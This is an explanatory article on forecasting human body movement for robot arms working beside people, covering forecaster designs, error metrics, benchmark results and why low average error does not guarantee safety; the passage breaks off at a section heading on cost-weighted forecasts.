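# Worst-case prediction of human movement for robots that work beside people

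## How robots forecast the movements of people beside them

Human motion prediction uses a record of how a person has just moved to forecast where their body will be over the next few tenths of a second or few seconds. Robot arms that work within reach of people can use these forecasts to slow down, go around or stop before hitting someone. Most forecasting methods predict the likely movement, and researchers score them by their average error. Worst-case prediction looks for harmful movements instead, such as a sudden reach that puts a forearm in the robot's way. The worst case depends on which movements the designer chooses to consider, and much of the disagreement in the field is over that choice.

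The established way of keeping people safe around robots does not use forecasts. Under the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-1, the robot stops when somebody enters a zone marked out in advance. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, call this approach highly conservative, meaning that it often stops the robot when nobody is in danger. The software counts every object in the zone as a person and treats the person as a cylinder that spans their full reach. With a usable forecast, the robot could keep working while somebody stands next to it.

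### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose a worker and a robot arm share a bench. The arm carries parts from a tray to a fixture, and the worker, who is driving screws, sometimes reaches across for more screws. If the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, a hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 30 centimetres before the arm stops. That speed is brisk but ordinary. Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, used it as the peak speed of a wooden hand to imitate sudden human movements.

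The system that Thumm and colleagues built shows the steps between a worker's movement and the robot arm's braking. Two cameras take 25 images a second, though the real robot uses a single depth camera. A neural network marks the joints in each image, and the software triangulates each joint's position in space by finding where the two cameras' lines of sight meet. The set of all joint positions at one moment is a *pose*. Many laboratories instead get poses from motion capture, in which cameras track markers on the person's body. This is more precise, but a worker has to wear the markers. The system passes the last two seconds of poses (50 in total) to the *forecaster*, a model that predicts the next ten. These extend 0.4 seconds ahead, which is the forecast's *horizon*.

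The *planner* is the part of the software that chooses the arm's movement, and a safety check called SARA shield tests those choices. At every control step, the check takes the next bit of the planned movement and adds a braking manoeuvre that ends in a standstill. It then compares the space the arm would sweep during both with the space the person might occupy. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm goes ahead. If they do, the arm follows the last manoeuvre that passed the check, which also ends in a standstill. An arm that starts from rest therefore always has a checked way to stop.

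The argument fails if the forecast ends before the arm has stopped. With a horizon of 0.2 seconds and a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, the forecast doesn't cover the last tenth of a second of the arm's movement. Thumm and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that a body part may move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, a figure from the standard ISO 13855. Each missing tenth of a second then adds 20 centimetres in every direction to the space the arm must avoid. At a crowded bench, that is enough to stop the arm permanently.

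The forecast horizon must cover at least the robot's stopping time plus the time needed to compute the forecast, because the worker keeps moving after the latest image is taken. Thumm and colleagues measured a median of about 66 milliseconds for the whole processing chain on a fast desktop computer. A hand moving at 1 metre per second travels about 6.6 centimetres in that time. The forecast itself took less than 5 milliseconds, and most of the time went on checking that the input resembled the training data. Some runs can take longer than the median, and the researchers leave guarantees on the running time to future work.

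Many systems forecast further ahead, since a planner that looks a full second ahead can steer around the worker instead of braking. Busellato and colleagues chose one second, which they call typical for tasks that people and robots share. But training on a longer horizon can make forecasts of the near future less accurate. In *Human Motion Prediction via Continual Prior Compensation*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared training a network on the near and far future together with training it on the near future only. The network trained only on the near future predicted it more accurately, because the far future is so uncertain that fitting it dominates the training. They now train in stages, starting with near poses. This is a reason not to use a long forecast by default for a robot that mainly needs to predict the next 0.3 seconds.

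### What training maximises and what the scores measure

In the most common set-up a pose has 22 joints with three coordinates each, so 66 numbers. The forecaster takes in ten poses (0.4 seconds) and returns 25 (one second), which makes 660 numbers in and 1,650 out. It learns from recordings in which the future is known. *Maximum-likelihood training* looks for the model settings $\theta$ that make the recorded futures as probable as possible:

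$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\,P(X_{\text{future}}\mid X_{\text{past}};\theta)$$

To compute this, one has to choose a shape for the probability. The forecaster of Busellato and colleagues predicts the palm of a hand, and for each coordinate it returns a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, in other words a bell curve. If the palm really ends up at $p$, the negative logarithm of the probability is, up to a constant,

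$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^{2}+\frac{(p-\mu)^{2}}{2\sigma^{2}}$$

and training makes this small. Suppose the forecast misses by 5 centimetres along one axis. If the network had claimed a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the penalty (in metres and natural logarithms) is 7.9. Had it claimed 20 centimetres, the penalty is −1.6, and for 5 centimetres it is −2.5, the lowest possible value for that miss. A network that claims too much certainty pays heavily, and one that claims too little pays somewhat. Most forecasters of whole bodies leave the variance out. With $\sigma$ fixed, only the squared miss matters, so maximum likelihood turns into least squares, and the sum of squared distances is what Tang and colleagues minimise in practice.

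Neither formula has a term for the robot. Both give the same weight to a clip of somebody stirring tea as to a clip of somebody lunging at a falling part, and there are many more clips of the first kind.

The usual score for a finished forecaster is the mean per-joint position error, or MPJPE:

$$\text{MPJPE}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \hat J_i-J_i\rVert$$

Here $N$ is the number of joints, $\hat J_i$ is the predicted position of joint $i$ and $J_i$ is its actual position. For example, a forecast of three joints might be off by (0, 0, 10) millimetres at the shoulder, (12, 16, 0) at the elbow and (40, 40, 20) at the wrist. These errors are distances of 10, 20 and 60 millimetres, so their mean, the MPJPE, is 30 millimetres. The error at the wrist, the joint closest to the robot, is twice that.

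Researchers use "400 ms" error to mean two different things. On the standard benchmark, it is the error in the tenth predicted pose alone, as in *Reverberation* (2025). Other researchers average the error over all the predicted poses, which gives a smaller number because the early poses are easier to predict. For a single point such as a palm, the two measures have separate names. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over all predicted steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step. A forecast that misses by 20, 40, 60 and then 80 millimetres has an ADE of 50 and an FDE of 80. The whole path matters when a robot is braking, but the FDE better shows how far a forecast has drifted by the end.

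### The main families of forecaster

The simplest forecaster repeats the last pose for the whole forecast horizon. Laplaza, Moreno and Sanfeliu (2024), in *Enhancing Robotic Collaborative Tasks Through Contextual Human Motion Prediction and Intention Inference*, note that early neural networks often had larger distance errors than this method. If a hand moves 10 centimetres to the right and a network forecasts 10 centimetres to the left, the error is 20 centimetres, while repeating the last pose would have given an error of only 10. Many networks today predict the difference from the last pose, so they start from a forecast of no movement and only have to learn the corrections.

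A constant-velocity forecaster assumes that each joint keeps its present speed and direction. If a hand is moving at half a metre per second, it predicts that the hand will be 20 centimetres further on after 0.4 seconds. That is right in the middle of a reach but wrong when the hand is about to stop at a screw box 12 centimetres away. Kalman filters and particle filters refine this method by keeping a running estimate of position and speed and correcting it with each measurement. Busellato and colleagues compared their network with both filters and with a simple linear predictor. At one second, all three were off by more than 18 centimetres, against 7.3 for the network. Hands in their recordings moved at about 0.17 metres per second on average, so a forecast that the hand would not move at all would have been off by an average of about 17 centimetres or less, provided the test clips resemble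 the rest. The network improves on that too, but by less than the published comparison suggests.

Their network is recurrent. A recurrent network takes in poses one at a time and carries a summary of the earlier ones from each step to the next. It also predicts future poses one at a time, using each prediction as if it were an observation to make the next, so a mistake in the first step affects all the later ones. Tang and colleagues say the approach's weaknesses are this accumulation of error and difficult training.

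Graph networks avoid the problem by producing all future poses at once. They treat the body as a graph with joints as nodes. Each layer computes a new description of each joint as a weighted sum of the descriptions of the others, using learned weights, so the elbow's motion can inform the forecast for the wrist. An influential design by Mao and colleagues links every joint to every other and learns during training which links matter. It also represents each joint's path as a sum of slow and fast cosine waves (the discrete cosine transform) and predicts the size of each wave, which makes the predicted movements smooth.

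Transformers use a mechanism called attention, which computes a new set of weights from each input. Attention can compare the last few frames with earlier parts of the same recording and use what followed those parts to predict the next movement, which suits a worker who repeats the same gesture. In *Robust Human Motion Forecasting using Transformer-based Model*, Valls Mascaro, Ma and colleagues (2023) built a small transformer for collaborative robots that needs only 0.4 seconds of observed movement. They also tested it with much of the body hidden from the camera, as often happens when a robot arm is in front of the worker.

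Some networks use neither graphs nor attention. siMLPe, from 2023, consists of fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. It matched or beat the more elaborate designs of its time on the standard benchmark, and most comparisons still include it as a baseline.

All of these methods return one future, or one future with a margin around it. If the worker is equally likely to reach left for screws or right for a drill, the single forecast that minimises squared error lies between the two, where the hand will almost certainly not go. Generative models instead turn random numbers into movements, so each draw gives a different future, and a planner can check its plan against every one. The first were variational autoencoders and adversarial networks, followed by diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step. Flow models, which learn a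 transformation from random draws to realistic movements, are among the newer kinds. *Gaussian-Mixture Latent Flow for Stochastic 3D Human Motion Prediction* (2026) describes one. The drawback of sampling is the time it takes, because a robot needs many samples within a few milliseconds.

### Scores on the standard benchmark

Nearly everyone tests on Human3.6M, a collection of 3.6 million body poses. Thumm and colleagues tabulate the published errors of several forecasters, including the frozen pose and siMLPe. Tang and colleagues reran siMLPe and applied their staged training to a strong graph network. *Breaking the Passive Learning Trap* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest errors in the table below. Its training method hides or distorts part of the observed movement, so that the network has to learn to restore it.

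| Forecaster | 80 ms | 160 ms | 320 ms | 400 ms | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last pose | 23.8 | 44.4 | 76.1 | 88.2 | Thumm and colleagues |
| One fully connected layer | 14.0 | 33.2 | 68.0 | 81.5 | Thumm and colleagues |
| siMLPe, as published | 9.6 | 21.7 | 46.3 | 57.3 | Thumm and colleagues |
| siMLPe, run again | 10.7 | 23.9 | 50.7 | 62.6 | Tang and colleagues |
| Graph network with staged training | 9.1 | 20.9 | 45.5 | 56.6 | Tang and colleagues |
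| Network that restores hidden joints | 8.8 | 17.7 | 37.1 | 48.0 | Hu and colleagues |

*Mean per-joint position error on Human3.6M, in millimetres.*

siMLPe's error is 60 per cent lower than that of a frozen skeleton at 80 milliseconds and 35 per cent lower at 400 milliseconds, but it grows sixfold between the two. Around the time the arm in the example comes to rest, even the better networks misplace the average joint by about 4 to 6 centimetres. At one second, the errors of the two newest entries are 9.2 centimetres (Hu and colleagues) and 10.9 centimetres (Tang and colleagues).

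The two siMLPe rows are a reason to be wary of small differences. The network's error at 400 milliseconds is 5.3 millimetres higher when another group runs it, and most new methods improve on their predecessors by less than that. Both groups report identical figures for the original graph network, so the gap probably comes from how each evaluated siMLPe. Hu and colleagues claim a larger margin, more than 8 millimetres at 400 milliseconds, but they measured it themselves. Their network's error at 400 milliseconds also depends heavily on the activity, and is 27 millimetres for eating but 70 for walking a dog.

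A more serious problem for robots is that the benchmark ignores where the person is. Before computing errors, researchers remove the position and rotation of the whole body, so that only its posture counts. If a worker steps 30 centimetres towards the arm and the forecaster fails to predict this change in position, the error does not increase. A robot, however, needs to know where the worker's hand is in the room. Nilavadi, Rudenko and Linder (2025) note in *UPTor* that only a few studies forecast posture and path together. Their own network, a graph network feeding a compact transformer, does so in room coordinates.

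### Recordings with and without a robot

Human3.6M also contains no robots. Eleven professional actors performed 15 everyday scenarios, such as talking on the phone, smoking and taking photographs, one person at a time. AMASS, the other large resource, merges many older motion-capture archives into a common format. Those archives mostly record walking, sport and daily activities. Laplaza and colleagues object that such data generally do not show how people behave near a robot, so the movements a forecaster must predict at work are distributed differently from those in its training data. People near a robot arm wait for it to pass, lean back from it or reach around it, and they may become less cautious after a week.

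There is much less data on people moving beside robots. In CHICO, 20 people work alongside a robot arm at industrial tasks such as polishing, for a little under two hours in total. HARPER has 41 minutes of 17 people with Spot, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog, and ten of its 15 actions involve physical contact, including some collisions. CoMaD covers kitchen work with a robot arm. *Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Lin and Cui, 2026) measures which joints move in each set. In HARPER people walk, so their hips travel a long way. In CHICO and CoMaD the hips hardly move and nearly all the motion is in the arms, as one would expect at a bench, so an average over all joints in those two sets mixes a few fast joints with many that are almost still. Liu and colleagues tested on only four people from CHICO and five from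 HARPER, which is weak evidence of how well a forecaster will predict the movements of a new employee.

When the recordings include a robot, a forecaster can take the robot's movement as an input. The simplest way is to treat the person and robot as one body, so CHICO's 15 human joints and 9 robot joints become a skeleton of 24 joints. Laplaza and colleagues' network for a handover task instead processes the positions of the tip of the robot's arm and of nearby obstacles in separate attention channels, then merges them with the person's movement. The network also estimates whether the person intends to cooperate.

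Giving a forecaster data on the robot does not reliably improve its predictions. Liu and colleagues trained a range of existing forecasters with and without these data. For siMLPe, adding the robot lowered the average error on CHICO from 51.7 to 50.4 millimetres, raised it on CoMaD from 28.4 to 29.7 and left it about the same on HARPER. IAFormer, a transformer designed for several people at once, got worse on all three datasets, with its error on CHICO rising from 56.5 to 72.2. Liu and colleagues argue that robot data act as interference unless the network can model the interaction. Adding the robot did lower the error of their own design, which handles it in a separate branch, by 0.6 to 1.9 millimetres on all three datasets. However, they had an interest in that result, and siMLPe was not designed for a skeleton that combines human and robot joints. People may also react visibly to the robot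 in only a small share of the frames, in which case even a good model of those reactions would barely change the average error.

The forecaster of Liu and colleagues takes in what the robot has done so far, but not what it is about to do. A planner choosing between a fast pass in front of the worker and a slow one behind therefore gets the same forecast for both, although the worker would presumably react to them differently. A better network with the same kind of input would still have this limit.

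### Three forecasters on assembly work

*Human Motion Prediction for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Falqueto, Basei and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison for the bench in the example. It describes three forecasters trained on HA4M, a set of recordings of people doing an assembly task. All three predict about 2 seconds ahead. The first, which is not a neural network, cuts the recorded work into gestures wherever the velocity of the hands changes, lines up gestures that follow the same path at different speeds, and sorts them into 100 clusters. To make a forecast, it finds the clusters closest to the current gesture and returns their typical course. The others are TransFusion, a diffusion model with a transformer inside, and Graph-Mixer, a graph network. Both extrapolate from only six frames, or 0.2 seconds.

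The clustering method had the lowest average error, at 71.6 millimetres, compared with 100.8 for TransFusion and 111.3 for Graph-Mixer. Assembly is repetitive, which gives a catalogue of typical gestures an advantage it would not have on Human3.6M. The test conditions also differed somewhat. Graph-Mixer had 20 passes through the training data and TransFusion had 500, and the clustering method worked on gestures of varying length while the networks predicted a fixed 60 frames.

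Falqueto and colleagues also give the 95th percentile, the value that one error in twenty exceeds. It is much larger than the mean: 182 millimetres for the clusters, 251 for TransFusion and 344 for Graph-Mixer. The variance they report for the clustering errors, 2.14, is inconsistent with their other figures, because a mean of 71.6, a 5th percentile of 7 and a 95th of 182 require a variance of at least about 800 square millimetres. The percentiles look plausible beside those of the two networks, so the mistake is more likely in the variance.

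The researchers have tested the forecasts in robot planning only in preliminary simulations, where a planner that used them found collision-free paths for the arm. Their plans include trials with a real arm and camera.

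## Why a low average error does not show that a robot is safe

A forecaster's average error can fall while the robot becomes no safer, or even more dangerous, if four premises are true. The first is that researchers train and score forecasters on averages over every moment and every joint. The second is that the moments when a robot could hurt somebody make up a small share of the recordings. The third is that forecasts are worse than usual at those moments. The fourth is that whether the arm hits somebody depends on the forecast error at that moment, however accurate the other forecasts are.

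Suppose two forecasters, A and B, each make 1,000 forecasts of where a worker's hand will be. A is wrong by 60 millimetres every time. B is wrong by 40 millimetres 990 times and by 400 millimetres 10 times. B's average error, the usual score, is (990 × 40 + 10 × 400) / 1,000 = 43.6 millimetres, more than a quarter lower than A's. If the robot stays 100 millimetres away from the predicted position of the hand, the hand never leaves this margin with A, but with B it is 300 millimetres beyond the edge 10 times.

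Percentiles may not reveal rare large errors either. B's median and 95th-percentile errors are both 40 millimetres, although ten of its 1,000 forecasts are bad. Falqueto and colleagues reported the 95th percentile for their assembly forecasts. At 25 forecasts a second, the 1,000 forecasts take 40 seconds, and the ten bad ones could all come from a single sudden reach that lasts 0.4 seconds.

B is still the better choice for some robots. With a margin of 50 millimetres, A fails every time and B only 10 times, and with a margin of 450 neither fails. To choose, a designer needs the whole distribution of errors, and the mean puts only a weak limit on it. Markov's inequality gives that limit for any distance $d$:

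$$P(\text{error}\ge d)\;\le\;\frac{\text{mean error}}{d}$$

For B, the inequality shows that at most 43.6 per cent of forecasts are wrong by 100 millimetres or more. The mean error would have to be 0.1 millimetres or less to show, on its own, that no more than one forecast in 1,000 is that wrong. The lowest published error at 400 milliseconds in the table above is 48 millimetres.

### What averaging does to a rare reach

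In the earlier example with three joints, the error at the wrist was twice the average, and with more joints the gap can be much wider. If a forecaster places the wrist of a 15-joint CHICO skeleton 300 millimetres from where it ends up and gets the other 14 joints exactly right, its MPJPE is 20 millimetres. That is less than half the lowest error Liu and colleagues report on CHICO at 400 milliseconds.

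Averaging over moments also affects what a network learns. Suppose that 100 recordings start in the same way, but in 95 of them the hand then stays on the bench, and in five it reaches 40 centimetres towards the robot's arm. As with the screws and the drill, the single forecast with the lowest squared error lies between the outcomes, here a reach of 2 centimetres. The single forecast with the lowest MPJPE, the standard score, is that the hand stays where it is. Its average error is 2 centimetres, compared with 38 centimetres for a forecast that the hand always reaches. In this example, a network therefore comes closer to ignoring the reach as its MPJPE improves.

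*Semantic Belief-State World Model for 3D Human Motion Prediction* (2026) attributes this kind of averaging partly to losses that penalise deviations symmetrically. Such a loss penalises a prediction that places the hand too close to the robot as much as one that places it too far away by the same distance.

Some researchers choose a score that leaves out the largest errors. *Comparing Utility of Inertial, Occupancy, Semantic, and Intent Information* (2026), which forecasts people's paths during daily tasks, reports the median error because a few very large errors skew the distribution. The median is a reasonable way to describe a typical forecast, but a safety engineer needs a measure of those very large errors.

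### How rare the dangerous moments are

There is little direct evidence on how often workers move into a robot's path. *Pose Forecasting in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), which introduced CHICO, notes that people and the arm sometimes collided because they had so little room, and that the researchers labelled these collisions. They happened in under two hours of recording. HARPER contains many more collisions, but only because its script includes them. Neither dataset measures how often a worker in a real factory moves into a robot's path. This is probably uncommon, since otherwise few factories would let people stand near the robot.

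Better data exist on abrupt movement in general. The test set in *Comparing Utility of Inertial, Occupancy, Semantic, and Intent Information* has 1,321 cases of steady movement and only 437 in which the person speeds up. The paper gives separate results for steady movement, turning, speeding up and slowing down, so that the easiest case does not dominate the score.

Rare large errors are also hard to rule out by testing. Suppose a forecaster makes 1,000 independent test forecasts and none is wrong by more than 100 millimetres. At 95 per cent confidence, this shows only that its true rate of such errors is below about 3 in 1,000. Consecutive forecasts of the same movement are not independent, so 1,000 of them provide weaker evidence.

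### Errors when people change their movement suddenly

HARPER, the set of recordings with a four-legged robot, is the best data for checking whether forecasts get worse when accuracy matters most, because it includes crashes. The table gives the errors of the network Liu and colleagues designed, which had the lowest average error of those they tested.

| Action in HARPER | Error at 0.4 s | Error at 1 s | Average over 1 s |
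|---|---|---|---|
| Follow in a circle, then avoid | 12.1 | 39.9 | 19.2 |
| Walk, then avoid to the right | 20.0 | 75.9 | 34.7 |
| Follow in a circle, then touch | 23.3 | 82.7 | 39.0 |
| All 15 actions | 29.3 | 100.1 | 47.7 |
| Walk, then crash sideways | 47.8 | 183.4 | 82.9 |
| Walk, then crash backwards | 58.5 | 209.1 | 97.2 |

*Mean per-joint position error in millimetres, from Liu and colleagues.*

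In the two crash actions, the average error is 1.7 and 2 times the overall average. Liu and colleagues attribute this to abrupt changes of movement, which are harder to predict, and list it as a limitation of their network. The error at the moment of impact may be even larger, because each average includes the walk beforehand.

In the same table, however, touching the robot and stepping aside to avoid it both have below-average errors, although the person is close to the robot in both. Sudden changes, rather than closeness, seem to make forecasts bad. For the worker at the bench, a routine reach past the arm is probably easy to forecast, while a grab at a falling screwdriver is not.

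Forecasters can also rank differently in a crash than they do on average. Over all actions, the network of Liu and colleagues has an average error at one second that is 5.4 millimetres lower than that of siMLPe with robot data. In the backward crash, its error is 4.8 millimetres higher (209.1 against 204.3). This reversal is small and occurs in one action at one horizon, and their network does better in most other comparisons. But someone choosing a forecaster for its behaviour in crashes would choose differently depending on which of the two figures they used.

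The differences in error between ordinary actions, such as eating and walking a dog on Human3.6M, also seem to come mostly from the actions themselves. *Scriboora* (2025) reports an MPJPE of 90 millimetres for eating and 235 for greeting. Replacing exact input poses with noisy ones added only 13 millimetres to the error for eating and 27 to the error for greeting.

### Equal errors with unequal consequences

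The size of a single error matters more than the mean, but its direction matters too, because two errors that add the same amount to the average can differ in how dangerous they are. If the arm is to the right of a worker's hand, a forecast that places the hand 10 centimetres too far right makes the arm keep an unnecessarily large distance, while one that places it 10 centimetres too far left may cause the arm to hit the hand.

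Self-driving cars offer an analogy. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the paths that planning software chose with those of an expert driver in 151 difficult traffic scenes. Annotators judged whether the difference between the paths added a danger. Poutine, the planner closest to the expert, was 2.44 metres away on average over five seconds, but it added a danger in 65 per cent of scenes. RAP, the furthest away at 2.62 metres, added a danger in 51 per cent. For any one planner, larger deviations tended to be more dangerous, but the link was weak across planners. With only three planners, whose average deviations differ by 7 per cent, chance could partly explain the reversed order, but it is less likely to explain the 65 per cent.

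*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between error and behaviour more directly. Eighty people, two at a time, built towers of blocks in a 3.5-metre square while a mobile robot drove among them. The robot used a different way of predicting people in each of five trials, from ignoring them to running a transformer. Lower average displacement error was associated with smoother human movement but lower productivity, and it had no significant relationship with the discomfort or workload people reported.

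Forecasts with the same average error can lead a robot to behave very differently. If a forecast underestimates a person's speed, the robot may try to pass in front of them and block their way. Stratton and colleagues sorted forecasts into groups with nearly equal average error and found that errors in speed and directness still varied widely within each group, even where the average error was low. They studied productivity and comfort at no more than 0.3 metres per second, so their results are little evidence about injuries, but they do show that one cannot predict a robot's behaviour from its forecaster's average error.

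A simple remedy is to count large errors separately. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) reports how often errors exceed a threshold, and the mean and median size of those that do. With a threshold of 100 millimetres, A has 0 such errors and B has 10. The paper describes its threshold as a practical tolerance, not a safety limit. A safety limit would have to be based on the robot's margin, speed and braking.

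Averages can also hide improvements. In *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026), a method that corrects forecasts of road users in selected scenes barely changed the average error. In the 10% of scenes where the original forecaster did worst, the gain was 9 to 19 times the average gain. Some of that may come from picking those scenes by the original forecaster's error, because almost any change to an unusually bad forecast is likely to help.

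### What likelihood training leaves out

Kedia, Dan and Choudhury (2023), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Joint Forecasting and Planning*, trace the problem to training. They write $c(\xi_R,\xi_H)$ for the *cost* of a robot's movement $\xi_R$ when the person's movement is $\xi_H$. The cost is high when the robot and the person collide. The usual approach, which they criticize on two grounds, trains a forecaster by maximum likelihood and then picks the robot movement with the lowest expected cost under the forecast.

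One reason is that frequent movements dominate the likelihood that the model is trained to maximize. A very rare movement contributes almost nothing to this objective, even if it would lead to a severe collision.

The other is that a small error in the predicted probabilities can become a large error in the expected cost. They measure the error by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

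$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_{E}\,\lvert P(E)-Q(E)\rvert$$

Let $P$ be the true distribution of the person's movements and $Q$ the forecast. If their total variation is $\varepsilon$ and costs range from 0 to $C_{\max}$, then

$$\bigl\lvert \mathbb{E}_{P}[c]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c]\bigr\rvert\;\le\; C_{\max}\,\varepsilon$$

Suppose the worker reaches into the arm's path 1 per cent of the time and the forecaster gives this a probability of 0.1 per cent. The total variation $\varepsilon$ is then 0.009. Suppose also that a collision has a cost of 1,000, slowing down has a cost of 5, and everything else has a cost of 0. If the arm keeps its speed, the true expected cost is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which is more than 5, so the arm should slow down. Under the forecast, the expected cost is only 1, so the planner keeps the arm at speed. The two expected costs differ by 9, which is exactly $C_{\max}\,\varepsilon$.

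This mistake barely affects the training objective. Maximum likelihood minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over what people really do, of the logarithm of the ratio of true to predicted probability. Here it is 0.014. In the earlier palm example, predicting a standard deviation of 20 centimetres when 5 was right gave a divergence of about 0.9, more than sixty times as much. Slightly better predictions of ordinary movements can therefore improve the objective much more than getting the rare reach right.

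How far this counts against likelihood itself is debatable. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, maximum likelihood would find the correct 1 per cent. But Kedia and colleagues are concerned with limited datasets, and a reach that never occurs in the data is a problem for any objective that uses only the data. Their inequality also gives only an upper limit, so the expected cost may not change at all if the forecaster misjudges, for example, how often a worker scratches an ear.

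There is some evidence that average displacement error, the usual score for forecasters, misses what matters for safety. In one study, a forecaster trained as the planner's opponent had an average displacement error 2 per cent higher than the ordinary forecaster's in a crowd simulator and 5 per cent higher on pedestrian recordings. Yet a planner trained against it had lower collision costs than the ordinary planner on the movements that actually followed.

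### Best, median and worst of many forecasts

When a forecaster produces many possible futures, or samples, researchers have to decide which one to score. *Best-of-many* error is the error of the sample closest to what the person did. *Median-of-many* is the middle error among the samples, and *worst-of-many* is the error of the sample furthest from what the person did. A forecaster can get a low best-of-many error by scattering its samples widely, because only one of them has to be close.

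Tian, Zheng and Liang (2025), in *PrediFlow*, report all three. In their system, a fast diffusion model called SwiftDiff drafts several futures from the person's recent movement. A second network, based on flow matching, then estimates the difference between each draft and the real movement, and the system adds this correction to the draft. The second network also takes in the robot's recent movement. It makes ten different corrections for each draft, which the system can average or apply separately to get ten futures. The two stages together take 12 milliseconds, within the 16.7 milliseconds between frames.

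The data come from 32 sessions in which a person and a robot arm took apart a desktop computer, in a different order each time. The recordings total more than two and a half hours, and four of the sessions served as the test. The system uses half a second of movement to predict the next two seconds.

| Forecaster | Best of many | Median of many | Worst of many |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanMAC, a diffusion model | 141 | 249 | 557 |
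| SwiftDiff alone | 163 | 248 | 506 |
| PrediFlow, corrections applied one by one | 150 | 223 | 416 |
| PrediFlow, corrections averaged | 159 | 221 | 374 |

*Average displacement error over two seconds, in millimetres, from Tian and colleagues.*

The averaged version cut median-of-many errors by 7 to 10 per cent and worst-of-many errors by 22 to 30 per cent compared with SwiftDiff alone, across four measures of distance. The best-of-many error rose by 2 to 18 millimetres on three of the four measures. HumanMAC has the lowest best-of-many error in the table and the highest worst-of-many error.

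The 22 to 30 per cent improvement does not show that the robot is safer. Worst-of-many measures how far the furthest sample is from what the person did on that occasion, so a forecaster can lower it by producing less varied samples. Suppose that nine samples show a worker continuing to fasten a screw and the tenth shows the worker lunging towards the robot's arm. On most days the worker keeps working, so the lunge is the worst sample. Removing it improves the score but leaves the planner without warning when the worker does lunge.

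Tian and colleagues argue that their system removes unrealistic extremes from its predictions while keeping meaningful variety, and that planning becomes less conservative because the predicted movements take up less of the shared space. To check the variety, they also compared the predictions with other recordings that began in a similar way. In this comparison, the median and worst errors fell but the best-of-many errors rose slightly, as one would expect if the predictions covered a little less of what people do. Tian and colleagues have not yet connected the predictions to a robot's planning, so the effect on collisions is unknown.

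A person could move more dangerously than in any of a model's samples. If the model gives a lunge a probability of 1 per cent, there is about a 60 per cent chance that none of 50 samples will include it ($0.99^{50}\approx 0.605$). It takes about 300 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the model gives the lunge zero probability, sampling will never produce it.

*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (2024) reports a simulated test of a robot that relied on a learned prediction model. When the simulated person ignored the robot, the robot did about as well as before, because the model's predictions still covered what the person did. Collisions became more frequent when the person always went for the goal the robot seemed to be heading for, behaviour that directly contradicted the model's training data.

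### What average accuracy is still good for

Forecasting can still help. *MOSAIC* (2024) tested a robot arm that stirred a pot while a person reached into it. With forecasts, the arm never collided with the person and stayed 74 per cent farther from the hand on average than when it used only the person's current pose. Without forecasts, it reacted late and collided 20 per cent of the time. The trial was small and compared forecasts with no forecasts, so it does not show that a forecaster with a 5 per cent lower average error is safer than another.

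Liu and colleagues argue that a lower MPJPE reduces uncertainty and allows tighter safety margins. This is true if all the errors shrink in proportion, because the largest errors then shrink too. Their network fits this condition fairly well, since adding robot data improved its average error more in the crash actions than in the rest. But the claim is not true in general, because B has a lower mean error than A and needs a margin more than six times as large.

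A stronger objection is that safety need not depend on the forecaster. A robot can have a separate safety layer that stops the arm whenever it might not be able to brake in time, whatever the forecast. A 400-millimetre error then leads to some delay but no injury. This is true if the layer ignores the forecast and assumes that the worker can move in any direction, but such a layer causes the frequent stops described earlier.

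The check that Thumm and colleagues use does depend on the forecast, so it is only as good as the region drawn around each predicted joint. Their forecaster is less accurate on average than the ones they compare it with. At 400 milliseconds, its average error is 69.4 millimetres, against 57.3 for siMLPe. They think this is because it predicts 13 joints and the others predict 22. The larger average error does not make their system unsafe, as long as the regions are large enough to contain the errors.

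### What "worst case" can mean

How much a safety layer protects the worker depends on which movements it guards against. Researchers use "worst case" for several different things, which for the worker's hand at the bench are:

- The hand moves straight at the arm at the highest speed the designer allows for, which at 2 metres per second is 60 centimetres in the 0.3 seconds the arm needs to stop.
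- The hand makes the most harmful movement that is still consistent with a model of what the worker may be trying to do, such as reaching for the screw box on the arm's side.
- The hand goes to the point nearest the arm within a region that contains its true position with a stated probability, say 99 per cent, which leaves one case in 100 outside.
- The hand moves normally, but a small change to the observed poses, chosen to do the most damage, ruins the forecast.
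- The hand makes the plausible movement that most increases the cost of the robot's current plan, according to a forecaster trained to find such movements.
- The worker behaves in whichever way, among those that a test can generate, makes the finished robot fail.

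## Forecasts that weight errors by their consequences

One way to improve a forecaster trained on average error is to change which errors count, so that it only has to correctly predict how much the person's movement makes the robot's plan better or worse. If a worker's hand will be 80 centimetres from the robot's arm and the forecast is 60, the arm can do the same thing either way. If the hand will be 5 centimetres away and the forecast is 15, the error is half as large, but the arm may hit the hand.

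After criticising likelihood training earlier in the year, Kedia, Dan and colleagues (2023) applied this idea in *ManiCast* to robot arms that work next to a person. Their main example is a kitchen where an arm stirs a pot while a cook drops in vegetables. An ordinary forecaster predicts well while somebody keeps stirring, but badly when a hand reaches over the pot.

### Matching the cost of a movement

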